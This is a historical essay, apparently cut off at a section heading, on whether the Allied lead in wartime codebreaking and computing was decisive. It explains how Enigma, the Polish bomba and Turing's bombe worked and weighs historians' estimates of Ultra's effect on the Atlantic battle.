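# Whether a wartime lead in computing gives a decisive military advantage

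## What "decisive" means and what computing meant in 1939

During the Second World War, Britain and the United States built machines to break ciphers, aim guns and do long calculations, and in several of these fields their enemies had nothing comparable. The long-running dispute over whether that lead was decisive is mostly about codebreaking. The best-known machines served Bletchley Park, the Buckinghamshire country house that was the centre of Britain's wartime codebreaking.

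In the popular account, the codebreakers and their machines won the war. In the 2014 film *The Imitation Game*, the mathematician Alan Turing builds a single machine, and five codebreakers then secretly run the Battle of the Atlantic from the room where it stands. Haigh and Priestley (2020), in *Contextualizing Colossus*, call the film silly but think it differs from other accounts more in degree than in kind. They argue that the British now credit the victory less to battlefields, factories and alliances and more to Bletchley Park.

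Allied leaders who used Bletchley's intelligence also praised it strongly. In July 1945 General Eisenhower, the supreme commander of Allied forces in Europe, wrote to Sir Stewart Menzies, the head of Britain's Secret Intelligence Service, that it had been "of priceless value to me" (Eisenhower Foundation, 2025). *The Historical Impact of Revealing The Ultra Secret*, by the American historian Harold Deutsch, quotes Churchill going further and telling King George VI that Britain owed its victory to Menzies's service. That story comes from Menzies himself, who had an interest in his service getting the credit.

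### Three claims under one word

People use "decisive" to make at least three different claims, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others. For example, an intelligence source can be extremely useful to a general without determining who wins the war.

One claim is that a lead decided a battle or a campaign. In February 1944 the Germans prepared a counter-attack against the Allied beach-head at Anzio, south of Rome. The Allies knew its time, direction and scale in advance from Ultra, the British name for intelligence from decrypting the more important enemy ciphers. Hinsley (1992) says in *The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War* that this saved the beach-head. Hinsley had joined Bletchley as a Cambridge student in 1939 and later wrote the official history of British wartime intelligence. If he is right, Ultra prevented a serious defeat, but even after losing Anzio the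 Allies would still have had armies in Italy and a far larger force preparing for Normandy.

Another claim is that a lead shortened the war. Hinsley argues that without Ultra, U-boats would have done too much damage to shipping for the Allies to invade Normandy in 1944, and he estimates the delay in years. On this account, the Allies may well have won without Ultra, but later. The time saved need not come from any one battle. Hinsley thinks Ultra rarely decided the fighting in Sicily and Italy, but that it helped the Allies pin down a million experienced German troops there with minimal effort.

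The strongest claim is that a lead in computing determined who won the war. Churchill's reported remark amounts to this claim, and Hinsley rejects it. Britain survived until June 1941 with little help from Ultra, and the Soviet Union survived the first German offensives with none, so far as Hinsley knew. The United States was in the war by the end of 1941, and Hinsley concludes that from then on the Allies would have won even without Ultra.

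Deutsch sets out how Ultra could have changed the course of the war by tipping one very close battle, the Battle of Britain, fought in the air in 1940. If Germany had won control of the air, it would probably have invaded Britain, with a considerable chance of success. With Britain defeated, Hitler's attack on the Soviet Union would have had much better prospects. This reasoning is sound enough if Ultra did tip the battle, but it appears not to have. Deutsch wrote when few of the records were open, and he called any verdict on the battle tentative. Hinsley, who had the records, found "no substance" in the claims that Ultra was of use in it.

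An advantage is decisive if a battle, campaign or war would have gone the other way without it, so the word means little unless one specifies which. Strictly, a lead that only brought victory sooner was not decisive for the war, however many lives it saved.

### Four questions

A computing lead is a period in which one side can do useful military calculation that the other cannot do, or cannot do in time. Four questions help in judging what any such lead was worth:

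1. How long did it last?
2. Did the enemy have an equivalent?
3. Did forces exist to act on the result?
4. What would have happened without it?

Leads in codebreaking came and went, sometimes at the worst moment. In March 1944 Bletchley broke the cipher on the radio link between Berlin and Field Marshal von Rundstedt, the German commander in the west, but the link was unreadable again by the landings in June. Hinsley notes that there was no Ultra about the German army for the first 48 hours of the assault. He adds that Bletchley did not regularly read the army's new keys for Enigma, the wheel-based cipher machine of the German armed forces, until 17 June, when the bridgehead was already safe. The knowledge that helped the landings was what the Allies had gathered beforehand.

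Germany was also reading British messages. John Ferris, who wrote an authorised history of Britain's signals intelligence agency, holds that Germany had the advantage early in the war because British communications were so insecure, according to the BBC's *Bletchley Park’s contribution to WW2 'over-rated'*. Counting only Allied successes therefore overstates the Allied lead. The lead depended on the difference between what each side could read, which until 1943 was sometimes small and sometimes in Germany's favour.

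Crete is the standard example of why intelligence needs forces that can act on it. In May 1941 the British had full details of the German plan of attack in good time and still lost the island, though German losses were so heavy that Hinsley calls the victory Pyrrhic. Deutsch quotes the codebreaking historian David Kahn on the general point: "Ultra itself became useful when we had the power to exploit it." Allied codebreaking became successful across the board at about the same time as Allied factories and armies did. Since either would be expected to bring a run of victories after 1942, it is hard to separate their effects.

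Asking what would have happened otherwise requires a counterfactual, an account of events with one factor removed. Hinsley distinguishes this from the ordinary historical work of finding out what Ultra contained, when it arrived, what else the commander knew and what orders followed. He admits that working out how the war would have gone without Ultra is a difficult and even dubious exercise, so he tries to depart as little as possible from what the records show about Ultra's actual effect. This works tolerably for the next week of a campaign but much less well for the next two years, because the people involved would have changed their plans too. Hinsley himself says that nobody can know what the Allies would then have decided about the atom bomb.

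Deutsch describes a further difficulty as the problem of the margin. If a victory needs 100 units of effort and the winning side musters 105, of which intelligence supplies 10, radar 15 and aircraft 20, then losing any one of the three would prevent the victory. Each is decisive in the strict sense, but none is the sole decisive factor. If the side musters 150, it could lose any one of them and still win, so none is decisive alone. Much of the disagreement among historians is about how close the total was to the amount needed, which depends on shipping, tanks and fuel as much as on ciphers.

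### Computing before computers

In 1939 a computer was usually a person. Observatories, insurance offices and artillery establishments employed rooms of clerks, many of them women, who worked through long calculations with printed tables and desk calculating machines. A mathematician broke the problem into steps simple enough for the clerks to carry out, and a second clerk often repeated the work as a check. The method was slow but could handle nearly any problem, and hiring more clerks made it faster.

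Punched-card machines mechanised repetitive clerical work. A clerk recorded each item as a pattern of holes in a card, and electrical machines sorted and counted the cards, added up the figures and printed totals. Governments used them for censuses and companies for accounts. The main British supplier, the British Tabulating Machine Company, was licensed to sell the technology of the American firm IBM throughout the British Empire. Its engineers later designed and built the bombe, the machine that searched for Enigma settings.

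Analogue devices instead represented a quantity by something physical, such as the angle of a shaft. Turning one shaft drove others through gears, and the answer appeared on a dial. The differential analyser, which Vannevar Bush completed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1931, solved equations of motion this way. Warships carried smaller devices of the same kind to aim their guns. Such a device gave its answer continuously while the target was moving, but its precision depended on how well its parts fitted, and it could solve only the kind of problem it was built for.

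The relay, a switch that an electromagnet opens and closes, came from telephone exchanges. Because a relay is either on or off, a set of them can store digits and carry out logical steps. George Stibitz at Bell Telephone Laboratories in New York used relays for a calculator that went into service in January 1940. Konrad Zuse, who had been building calculating machines in Berlin since the mid-1930s, finished one made of relays, the Z3, in 1941.

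Electronic valves (vacuum tubes, to Americans) could switch far faster than relays because their only moving parts were electrons. In 1939 they were used mainly to amplify signals, but a few people had tried other uses. The physicist Charles Wynn-Williams had built electronic counters for particle physics, and the engineer Tommy Flowers had tried out electronics for switching telephone calls at the Post Office research station at Dollis Hill, in north-west London. Flowers headed a group of about fifty staff there when the war began. Haigh and Priestley put great weight on institutions of this kind, with their workshops, trained people and experience of procurement. Their argument has merit, but Germany also had telephone engineers and punched-card machines, so having these resources does not explain why one side got ahead.

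None of this fits the modern meaning of "computer" exactly. Flowers's later codebreaking machine, Colossus, is popularly known as the first programmable electronic computer, but Haigh and Priestley (2018), in *Colossus and Programmability*, point out that nobody called it a computer at the time. The label hardly matters for a military lead, since Colossus counted and compared, which was what the codebreakers needed. Machines did not replace the clerks, either. Thomas Haigh wrote in *Communications of the ACM* in 2017 that by early 1945 more than 10,000 people, most of them women, worked directly on British codebreaking.

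### From the enemy's radio to the commander's desk

A cipher turns a readable message, the plain text, into an unreadable one, the cipher text, by changing its letters according to a rule. (A code, strictly speaking, replaces whole words or phrases with groups of letters or digits from a book.) The key is the part of the rule that the sender and receiver agree on for a period. A simple cipher moves every letter forward in the alphabet by a fixed number of places, and that number is the key. With a key of 3, ATTACK becomes DWWDFN.

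An eavesdropper could break that cipher by trying all 25 shifts. He could also guess that the message contains the word ATTACK, a kind of guess called a crib. Lining it up with DWWDFN shows that the key is 3, and he can then read every other message sent with that key. Enigma was far harder to break because its wheels turned with each letter typed, so the same letter came out differently at different points in a message, and because it had too many possible keys for anyone to try one by one. Manufacturers had sold commercial versions since the 1920s, so its basic design was no secret. The settings were secret, and the Germans changed them daily, so a codebreaker who succeeded on Monday had to start again on Tuesday.

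Finding the key was only one stage in a longer process:

1. **Interception.** Radio operators had to pick the signal out of thousands of others and write it down correctly. Messages sent by land-line never reached them, and for that reason Ultra contained little about German ground forces in France until early 1944.
2. **Decryption.** Codebreakers recovered the key, with or without a machine, and clerks then used it to turn the intercepted messages back into German.
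3. **Translation and comment.** Staff sorted messages by urgency, repaired garbled passages, translated them and looked up names and units in a vast card index. Deutsch reports that the index was so valuable that staff photographed it from time to time and buried the copies under the Bodleian Library in Oxford.
4. **Delivery.** Advisers decided who needed the information and sent it in a secure cipher to special units at the main headquarters. American commands had their own arrangements. Hilles, in *The Origin and Development of 3-US*, a short history of the American section at Bletchley, describes how it trained officers to handle Ultra in the field, fourteen of them by mid-June 1944.
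5. **Use.** A commander had to believe the report, and have the time and the means to do something about it.

Every stage takes time, and a message loses value as it ages. A convoy making eight knots covers about 190 nautical miles in a day, so a week-old report of its position is wrong by well over a thousand. Early in the war, delays could be much longer. Deutsch mentions a setting for a message of 26 October 1939 that the codebreakers did not solve until 17 January 1940, twelve weeks later. The Germans had the same trouble. In the first twenty days of March 1943 they intercepted and decrypted 175 messages to and from Allied convoys in the North Atlantic but finished only ten in time to use them, so the number of messages broken overstates their success.

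At the other extreme, the British commander, Montgomery, received Rommel's plan to attack at Medenine in Tunisia the evening before the attack in March 1943, at about the same time as Rommel's own superior in Italy. Even this may not have been decisive. Hinsley judges that the British were already learning enough from field intelligence and air reconnaissance.

Some information stays useful for longer. A division's name, strength and commander may not change for months, and a puzzling message may make sense only when read with another from the previous spring. Before the Normandy landings, the Allies had identified and located 58 German divisions in the west, with only two errors that mattered in the fighting. They did this by combining many messages with other sources. Speed mattered less than patience for this work, which is one reason a lead in computing might show no effect on any particular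 day but a large one over a year.

### Thirty years of silence

Historians could not test any of this for a generation because staff at Bletchley had sworn lifelong secrecy, backed by the Official Secrets Act. Campbell, in *An Update on the Interpretation of the Ultra Documentation*, notes that most of the official historians of British strategy and campaigns did not know about Ultra. Their detailed volumes described commanders making good guesses but could not explain how. Hinsley observes that these books already included Ultra's effects, without identifying them as Ultra's. Even Kahn's 1967 history of codebreaking recorded no Western success against Enigma.

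Deutsch gives several motives for the Allies' silence after 1945. They did not want to give the defeated countries an excuse for losing. They feared that Moscow and people at home would accuse them of withholding vital intelligence from the Soviet Union. They also wanted to protect techniques that still worked and to avoid prompting the Soviets to improve their ciphers.

The secret came out gradually. In 1972 Sir John Masterman published his account of Britain's wartime double agents, which hinted at an unnamed source behind their success. He published it in the United States, out of reach of the Official Secrets Act. F. W. Winterbotham's *The Ultra Secret* named the source in 1974, and the British archives released the first batches of decrypts in 1977. The volume was daunting, with roughly 324,000 decrypts from naval Ultra alone between June 1941 and January 1945. Tracing how messages led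 to decisions was harder, because Ultra reports went to field headquarters in single copies that the recipients had to return for destruction. Colossus stayed secret longer than the breaking of Enigma. When the computer scientist Brian Randell published his description of it in 1980, the British government was still trying to hold information back, and early histories had credited Enigma with everything Bletchley produced.

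## Breaking Enigma with the bombe, 1938–1941

The British bombe grew out of a Polish machine, and both depended on details of how Enigma worked and how German operators used it. An Enigma looked like a typewriter with a panel of 26 lamps, one for each letter, behind the keys. When the operator pressed a key, a lamp lit, and an assistant wrote down its letter. According to Copeland's *Enigma*, the German navy adopted the machine in 1926, the army in 1928 and the air force in 1935.

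### How Enigma worked

Pressing a key sent an electric current along this path:

1. **Plugboard.** Short cables joined some of the letters in pairs. If a cable joined Q and Y, pressing Q sent the current into the wheels at Y. A letter without a cable went straight through.
2. **Wheels.** The current crossed three wheels from right to left. Each wheel had 26 contacts on either side and a maze of wires between them, so a current that entered at one letter usually left at another.
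3. **Reflector.** A fixed part at the far end sent the current back through the same three wheels by a different route.
4. **Plugboard again.** The current passed through the plugboard a second time and lit a lamp.

The right-hand wheel advanced one place with every key press. At a certain point in its turn it advanced the middle wheel, and the middle wheel did the same to the left-hand one, roughly like a car's mileage counter. The wiring between keys and lamps therefore changed with every letter. Pressing O eight times might light Q, M, P, W, A, J, Y and R.

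The reflector made the machine easy to use. If O lit Q at a given setting, then Q lit O at the same setting, so the receiver only had to set up his machine the same way and type the cipher text. But the reflector also meant that no letter could light its own lamp.

Printed tables gave each network of users its key for the day: which wheels to insert and in what order, where to fix the lettered ring around each wheel, and which letters to join on the plugboard. For each message, the operator also chose the starting positions of the three wheels, called the message setting, and had to tell the receiver what they were.

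From December 1938 the army and air force chose their three wheels from a set of five, which gives 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 possible orders. Each wheel could start in any of 26 positions, so each order had 26 × 26 × 26 = 17,576 starting positions. That makes 60 × 17,576 = 1,054,560 settings, a large number but a feasible one for a machine to search.

The plugboard made the total enormous. The standard wartime practice was to use ten cables, which joined twenty letters and left six alone. The number of ways to do this is

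26! ÷ (6! × 10! × 2¹⁰) ≈ 150 million million.

The divisions remove arrangements that differ only in the order of the six spare letters, the order of the cables, or which end of a cable goes where. Carter, in *The Turing Bombe*, multiplies this by the wheel settings and arrives at about 1.58 × 10²⁰ possibilities. Testing a million of them every second would take about five million years. (The ring positions do not add to this total, because they do not create any new electrical paths.)

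However, the plugboard was weaker than these figures suggest, and the British bombe exploited two of its weaknesses. The plugboard's cables always joined letters in pairs, and they stayed in place for the whole message while the wheels moved with every letter.

### The Polish bomba

Late in 1932 Marian Rejewski, a mathematician at the Polish Cipher Bureau, worked out the internal wiring of Enigma's wheels with the help of key tables that a German informant had passed to French intelligence. The French had offered the British some of the informant's documents in 1931, but the British apparently showed little interest. From 1933 until the end of 1938 the Poles regularly read German army messages, and early in 1938 they were decoding about 75 per cent of the Enigma messages they intercepted.

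The Poles broke Enigma by attacking the message setting, the wheel position at which the operator began typing a message. From September 1938 a German operator picked two groups of three letters, for example VAK and RBG. He sent VAK unenciphered, turned his wheels to VAK, typed RBGRBG and sent the six letters that lit up, perhaps PRUKAC. Then he turned the wheels to RBG and typed the message. He typed RBG twice to guard against poor radio reception, but from the repetition the Poles knew that the first and fourth of the six letters stood for the same letter, as did the second and fifth, and the third and sixth.

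Occasionally the same letter appeared twice in the enciphered group, three places apart, as in WAHWIK. W must have produced the same letter at two wheel positions three steps apart, which happens at only some of the 17,576 positions. One such group left too many possible positions, so the Poles looked for three messages from the same day, with W in the first and fourth places of one, the second and fifth of another, and the third and sixth of the last. The operators' unenciphered groups showed how far apart the wheels' starting positions were for the three messages.

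The *bomba* searched for a position that fitted all three clues. It consisted of six replica Enigmas, linked in three pairs and turned by an electric motor. It stopped when all three pairs showed a match at the same time. A full search took about two hours, compared with roughly 200 hours by hand. By mid-November 1938 the Poles had six of these machines, one for each possible order of the three wheels then in use.

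This advantage lasted about a month. In December the Germans added two wheels, which raised the number of possible wheel orders from six to sixty. Rejewski and his colleagues worked out the new wiring because the Nazi party's intelligence service was carelessly still using an older procedure that they could break. But their factory could not make replica wheels fast enough, so they could read army and air force traffic only on days when the Germans used the three original wheels, about one day in ten.

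The *bomba* also ignored the plugboard, so it worked only on days when no cable affected the repeated letter. In January 1939 the Germans raised the number of cables from 5–8 to 7–10, which made such days rarer. On 1 May 1940, the army and air force stopped enciphering the message setting twice. This removed the repetition that both the *bomba* and a parallel technique using perforated sheets of paper relied on.

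The Poles had already shown British and French visitors a replica Enigma, the *bomba*, the sheets and the wheel wiring at a meeting in July 1939 at Pyry, near Warsaw. Dillwyn Knox, a veteran British codebreaker, had been unable to work out how the plugboard connected to the wheels. He learned that the Germans had simply wired it in alphabetical order. Copeland thinks that without the Poles, Knox and Turing might not have known the wheel wiring until May 1940, when the British captured several machines in Norway. By that estimate, the meeting saved them about ten months.

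### How a crib removes the plugboard

Knox realized at Pyry that the Germans might drop the doubled message setting at any moment. He and Turing therefore considered a machine that would attack the text of the message using a crib, a guess at part of the original wording. These guesses came from routine messages. Weather stations began their reports the same way day after day, and one station confirmed every evening that it had lit its beacons as ordered.

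Turing (1999), in *Turing's Treatise on Enigma*, a manual that he wrote at Bletchley in 1940, explains the method with the German for "no additions to preliminary report". The first thirteen letters line up like this:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cipher text | D | A | E | D | A | Q | O | Z | S | I | Q | M | M |
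| Crib | K | E | I | N | E | Z | U | S | A | E | T | Z | E |

The codebreaker first had to find where in the message the crib belonged. Enigma never enciphered a letter as itself, so a placing was wrong if any letter of the crib matched the cipher letter above it. For example, sliding this crib one place to the right puts its second letter, E, under the E at position 3 of the cipher text, which rules out that placing. For a crib of 25 letters, the full length of Turing's example, this test rules out about five in eight wrong placings.

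The codebreaker next looked for loops. At positions 2 and 5, the machine turned E into A. If a cable joined E to some unknown letter, its plugboard partner, then the wheels must turn E's partner into A's partner at position 2, and A's partner back into E's at position 5. So if the codebreaker feeds E's partner through the wheels at position 2, then feeds the result through at position 5, he must get back the letter he started with, whatever the cables are.

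Turing worked through the example using alphabets from a simplified one-wheel machine. Suppose E's partner is X. At position 2 the wheels turn X into N, and at position 5 they turn N into W. E would then have both X and W as partners, which is impossible, so the guess is wrong. If E's partner is L, the wheels turn L into H and then H back into L, so the guess remains possible.

One loop is not enough, because wrong guesses can pass by luck. With these alphabets ten of the 26 letters get through the loop at positions 2 and 5. The crib has another loop at positions 3 and 10, where E and I change places, and a longer one through positions 2, 23 and 3. Trying three guesses against all of them gives:

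| Guess for E's partner | Positions 2, 5 | Positions 3, 10 | Positions 2, 23, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | X → N → W, fails | not needed | not needed |
| Y | Y → E → Y, holds | Y → J → Y, holds | Y → E → G → T, fails |
| L | L → H → L, holds | L → S → L, holds | L → H → S → L, holds |

L is the only one of the 26 letters to pass all three tests. When the wheels are in the wrong position, usually no letter passes, and the codebreaker can reject the position without knowing anything about the plugboard cables. He considers 26 possible partners for a single letter instead of 150 million million plugboard settings. This reduces the search to the million or so wheel settings.

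The bombe did this electrically. It contained replica Enigmas without plugboards, which operators wired in chains that copied the loops in the crib. At first Turing planned to test one guess for E's partner at every wheel position before trying the next guess. He then found a way to test all 26 at once, by feeding each false conclusion back in as a new guess. In the example, X leads to W, W leads to another letter, and so on. At a wrong position the current would normally spread to all 26 wires, but at the right one it could not get from a false guess to the true partner, so at least one wire carried no current and the machine stopped.

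A crib needed about three loops for the current to spread reliably, and few messages had cribs with that many. Gordon Welchman, another Cambridge mathematician, solved this with the "diagonal board", which used the fact that if A's partner is G, G's partner must be A. The board had a terminal for each possible pairing and permanent wires that applied every conclusion in both directions. With it, a crib with one loop, or sometimes none, was enough.

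Turing's formula lets us calculate how much this helped. A crib with *c* loops leaves about 26⁴⁻ᶜ candidates for each wheel order, so two loops leave 676. If the crib links ten different letters, requiring their partners to come in consistent pairs cuts those 676 to about eleven.

Each stop gave only a possible wheel order, a set of wheel positions and one plugboard pair. Clerks then worked out the other pairs and threw out any stop that led to a contradiction, such as both A and V having G as their partner. A typical crib produced about four false stops for every wheel order. The clerks could complete the key and read the day's messages only after this checking. Carter points out that the bombe did no numerical calculation and was not a computer. It did, however, mechanise a search that no number of clerks could have done in time.

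### From one machine to two hundred

Harold Keen, chief engineer of the British Tabulating Machine Company, was in charge of building the bombes. The prototype, called Victory, arrived at Bletchley on 18 March 1940 according to Copeland, though Haigh and Priestley date its arrival to May. It had no diagonal board, and Turing's section seems to have kept it for work on the naval cipher. Erskine, in *Breaking Naval Enigma (Dolphin and Shark)*, says improved machines with the board came into service from September 1940. Other accounts date the first to August.

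Turing reportedly boasted that ten machines would be enough to break Enigma and keep it broken. The approximate number of British three-wheel bombes grew as follows:

| Date | Machines |
|---|---|
| Spring 1940 | 1 |
| Autumn 1940 | 2 |
| Summer 1941 | 4 to 6 |
| December 1941 | 12 |
| December 1942 | 40 |
| December 1943 | 87 |
| May 1945 | 155 |

The number of British bombes passed 200, including the faster machines built for the German navy's four-wheel Enigma. Most of the operators were Wrens, members of the Women's Royal Naval Service. At one stage planners expected to need about 700 Wrens to run 70 machines around the clock.

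In 1940 Turing estimated that a run through all 17,576 positions would take about 25 minutes. Carter gives 18 minutes, with three wheel orders tested at once. At that speed, one machine needs twenty runs, or six hours, to cover all 60 orders, not counting setup and checking. Each key lasted one day, so a single bombe could take a quarter of that time to find it, and longer if the first crib was wrong. Naval Enigma, with 336 wheel orders, took more than five times as long.

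More machines alone would not have solved this, because Erskine is surely right that "without cribs, the bombes were useless". To find cribs, codebreakers had to know what German units habitually wrote, which they learned by reading a great deal of their traffic. They therefore had to have broken the cipher already before they could keep breaking it by machine. Bletchley started by hand. By January 1940 it had punched two complete sets of the Polish perforated sheets and was sending one to Rejewski's team, then in exile in France. The Poles broke the first wartime traffic in the middle of that month, and Bletchley followed a few days later.

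### What the first decrypts achieved

When the Germans changed their procedure on 1 May 1940, the sheets stopped working on every network except the one Bletchley called Yellow. Yellow served all three German forces in the Norwegian campaign and closed down on 14 May. Bletchley got back into the air force's traffic on 20 May by exploiting lazy operators. Some, for example, left the wheels where the last message had ended, or turned just one of them a few clicks, instead of picking a fresh position for enciphering the next message setting. Bletchley therefore produced the decrypts from Norway and France without the bombe.

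The decrypts also seem to have done very little for the armies. Hinsley says they were plentiful during the Norwegian campaign and the last phase of the battle in France, but nobody could put them to practical use. He blames a lack of expertise and of procedures for keeping the communications secure. A commander could not safely receive this material over ordinary military channels, since one careless signal might have led the Germans to change the cipher. A decrypt about an unfamiliar air force unit meant little until someone had learned what the unit was and how its staff wrote.

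Even with good delivery, the decrypts probably could not have saved France. German tanks reached the Channel coast on 20 May, the day Bletchley began reading the German air force's messages again. By then the Allied armies in the north were cut off and had few reserves to act on a warning.

The Battle of Britain is a better test, because it came later and Britain did have forces ready to respond. Hinsley found that Ultra was of no use in the battle, against the threat of invasion, or during the Blitz, the German night bombing that followed. He says the intelligence that was improving in those months came from other sources, including prisoners, captured equipment, air photographs and the enemy's tactical radio. His lecture doesn't set out the evidence for these claims, but they are easy to believe, because Bletchley had one or two bombes that autumn and was reading a limited part of German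 traffic.

In January 1941 decrypts began to confirm reports that Germany was gathering forces to attack Greece, and then became a better guide than the reports. Hinsley thinks the decrypts might have shown that no force Britain could spare from the Middle East would stop the attack. The British government therefore had useful intelligence in time for a major decision, but it sent troops anyway for other reasons. When the Germans attacked in April, Ultra could not prevent a British defeat, but decrypted German air force messages about the army's advance limited it by helping the British to retreat in good order.

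The first clear success came at sea. At the end of March 1941, a few German and Italian decrypts reached the British Mediterranean fleet in time for it to intercept an Italian force off Cape Matapan, in southern Greece, and sink three heavy cruisers and two destroyers. Hinsley says the decrypts made the victory possible, which would make them decisive for the battle. Britain still lost the campaign in Greece, where the Germans had overrun the mainland by the end of April. The bombe was not responsible for all of the success at Matapan, because the Italian navy's Enigma had no plugboard and Knox had broken that type by hand in 1937.

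At Matapan, unlike in Norway, the British could get a decrypt to a commander who could act on it at once. Decrypts also reached the commander at Crete in May, but the defenders had almost no air cover and had lost much of their heavy equipment in Greece.

Coverage was also still narrow. Apart from Yellow, Bletchley regularly obtained Enigma decrypts from only two keys, both air force, in the twelve months from spring 1940. The British could not break the army's Enigma, which carried most of what a general fighting Rommel needed to know. Hinsley thinks this narrow coverage is partly why Ultra did nothing to avert Rommel's first advance in North Africa or the failure of two British attempts to drive him back in May and June 1941.

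The first year's decrypts won no battles at the time, but they gave Bletchley a familiarity with German messages that it drew on for later cribs, and they started its files on the German air force. Hinsley counts the knowledge built up in those files since spring 1940 as one reason the Allies understood the enemy's strength and problems so well when they landed in Sicily in July 1943.

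## Allied codebreaking in the Atlantic, 1941–1945

The Battle of the Atlantic, fought over the shipping route between North America and Britain, lasted nearly the whole war. German submarines, called U-boats, tried to sink merchant ships faster than the Allies could build them. Many of these ships sailed in convoys, large groups under naval escort. A convoy is hard to find in an ocean, so the U-boats spread out in patrol lines across its likely path, and their commander, Admiral Karl Dönitz, directed them by radio from shore.

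Those orders were encrypted with Enigma, so anyone who could read them knew where the patrol lines were, and the Admiralty, which ran the British navy, could send a convoy around those lines. Evasive routeing, as this was called, suited a country short of warships because it took only a radio message and a change of course. British forces in Greece and Crete had been too weak to gain much from their decrypts, but even a weak side could use them at sea.

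### How Bletchley got into naval Enigma

Bletchley had been reading the German air force's Enigma for about a year before it could read the navy's regularly. Naval operators chose their three wheels from eight, and they took their message settings from a book instead of making them up, so Bletchley could not exploit the kind of lazy choices that had helped it read air force messages. It also had almost no cribs (known or guessed pieces of the original text) because it had read so little naval traffic.

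The Royal Navy got around this by capturing German documents and equipment. The British took two of the German navy's extra wheels from the captured crew of U-33 in February 1940 and obtained the last one in August. Material from a commando raid on the Lofoten Islands in Norway helped Bletchley break some of the traffic for February and April 1941, but hardly any of it in time to be useful. The Royal Navy then planned operations to seize two German weather ships, the *München* and the *Lauenburg*. The keys from these ships let Bletchley read the U-boats' messages for June and July 1941 with little delay.

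The captured keys ran out at the end of July. By then the codebreakers knew the traffic well enough to continue with cribs and bombes. Erskine describes two main sources of cribs:

- **Weather reports.** U-boats shortened their weather observations with a code book before enciphering them on Enigma. The German navy reused the observations in a weather cipher that Bletchley could read. The *München* had carried a copy of the code book, so Bletchley could work out exactly what the U-boat had typed.
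- **The dockyard cipher.** Some small German vessels had no Enigma, so the navy sent certain messages twice, once on Enigma and once in a hand cipher that Bletchley could break. The Royal Air Force sometimes laid mines just to provoke such messages about which channels were clear.

Two shortcuts saved bombe time. Books from U-110, which the British captured in May 1941, helped Bletchley develop a hand method called Banburismus for identifying the right-hand wheel. Knowing that wheel for certain would cut the 336 possible wheel orders to 42. The Germans also changed the wheel order only every second day, so once Bletchley had the first day's order, it could find the second day's key in under 20 minutes of bombe time if it had a crib.

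From August 1941 to the end of January 1942, Bletchley read the U-boats' messages within 36 hours, often soon enough to divert a convoy, according to Keegan's *The Battle of the Atlantic* (2007). On the morning of 12 October 1941, Bletchley began deciphering messages from two days earlier. At 10:40 it gave the Admiralty the positions of four U-boats that threatened convoy SC 48, on its way from Nova Scotia to Liverpool. Half an hour later London asked Washington to divert the convoy, which had its new orders by 13:15. Three days later U-553 found it by chance, and the convoy lost three ships. Bletchley decrypted the orders to U-553 and its neighbours 26 hours too late.

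### How many ships it saved in 1941

Hinsley considers the second half of 1941 the period of the first victory over the U-boats, and he credits that victory entirely to Ultra. U-boats sank an average of 282,000 tons of shipping a month from March through June, and 120,000 tons a month from July through December. He cites a calculation that, allowing for the growing number of U-boats at sea, Ultra saved about 1.5 million tons of shipping, or 350 ships.

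A drop of 162,000 tons a month comes to about 970,000 tons over six months, or two-thirds of the estimate. The other third is an allowance for ships that the additional U-boats would have sunk if they had been as successful as those of the spring, which nobody can check. Germany also moved 21 U-boats, a third of its operational fleet, to the Mediterranean during these months, and in November it temporarily withdrew the rest from the North Atlantic. Hinsley attributes the Mediterranean move to Ultra too, because decrypts had helped the British sink so many Axis supply ships there. But evasive routeing did not save the ships that survived because the U-boats had left. Erskine thinks that routeing saved hundreds of thousands of tons in all, but he calls an estimate of 1.5 to 2 million over-simplistic.

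There is also some doubt about the timing. Jens Oehlen (2025), in *Enigma*, plotted the number of merchant ships that U-boats sank each month and found little change around the time the Allies first broke the cipher. He suggests that the Allies were still learning to use what they read. His finding does not directly contradict Hinsley, who averaged tonnage over several months, because a gradual decline could show up in an average without an obvious break in a monthly chart. Still, if routeing had worked as dramatically as Hinsley believes, the effect would probably be visible in the chart. Evasive routeing probably saved many ships in 1941, but 350 looks like a generous estimate.

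### The fourth wheel

On 1 February 1942 the Atlantic U-boats switched to a separate key, which the British called Shark, and to an Enigma with a fourth wheel. The new wheel was really half of a split reflector, and operators could not exchange it for any of the other eight. The number of wheel orders therefore stayed at 336 instead of rising to 3,024. But the operator could set the new wheel in any of 26 positions, each of which amounted to a different reflector, so the number of settings to search became

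336 × 17,576 × 26 ≈ 154 million,

compared with 5.9 million before. Erskine calculates that a bombe run through 60 wheel orders took about 17 hours for the three-wheel machine and would have taken 442 hours, or 18 days, for the four-wheel one. (He appears to count one wheel order at a time. Testing three at once would cut both figures to a third and leave the ratio the same.)

Bletchley had known the new wheel's wiring since December 1941, but the wheel made the search larger. The Germans had also issued a new edition of the weather code book, which deprived Bletchley of the cribs that the bombes needed.

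The solution again came from a capture. On 30 October 1942, three British sailors retrieved the new code book and the one U-boats used for reporting convoys from U-559 as it sank off Port Said, Egypt. Two of the sailors, Anthony Fasson and Colin Grazier, died. After hundreds of bombe runs, Bletchley found that U-boats sent their weather reports with the fourth wheel in the one position where the new machine behaved exactly like the old one. The existing bombes could therefore recover the rest of the key from a weather report, which left only 26 positions of the fourth wheel to try on other messages. By 13 December, Bletchley was sending U-boat positions to the Admiralty again.

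Bletchley lost access to Shark again on 10 March 1943, when the Germans replaced the weather code book, but regained it after nine days by using U-boats' short reports of convoy sightings as cribs. By then Britain and the United States were building faster bombes with a fourth wheel. The first British ones entered service in June 1943 and the first American ones in August. The US Navy had 50 running by mid-November and took over the work on Shark at the end of the year.

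| Period | Access to the U-boats' messages |
|---|---|
| Before June 1941 | Almost nothing in time to use |
| June–July 1941 | Little delay, with captured keys |
| August 1941–January 1942 | Up to about 36 hours' delay |
| February–mid-December 1942 | None |
| Mid-December 1942–9 March 1943 | Often late in December, about a day's delay in February |
| 10–18 March 1943 | None |
| 19 March–June 1943 | Most days |
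| July–August 1943 | Up to 26 days' delay for some keys |
| September 1943–May 1945 | Usually within a day |

The U-boats gave up the main convoy routes in May 1943, before any four-wheel bombe was in service. The decrypts that helped defeat them that spring came from three-wheel bombes and captured codebooks.

### The blackout as a natural experiment

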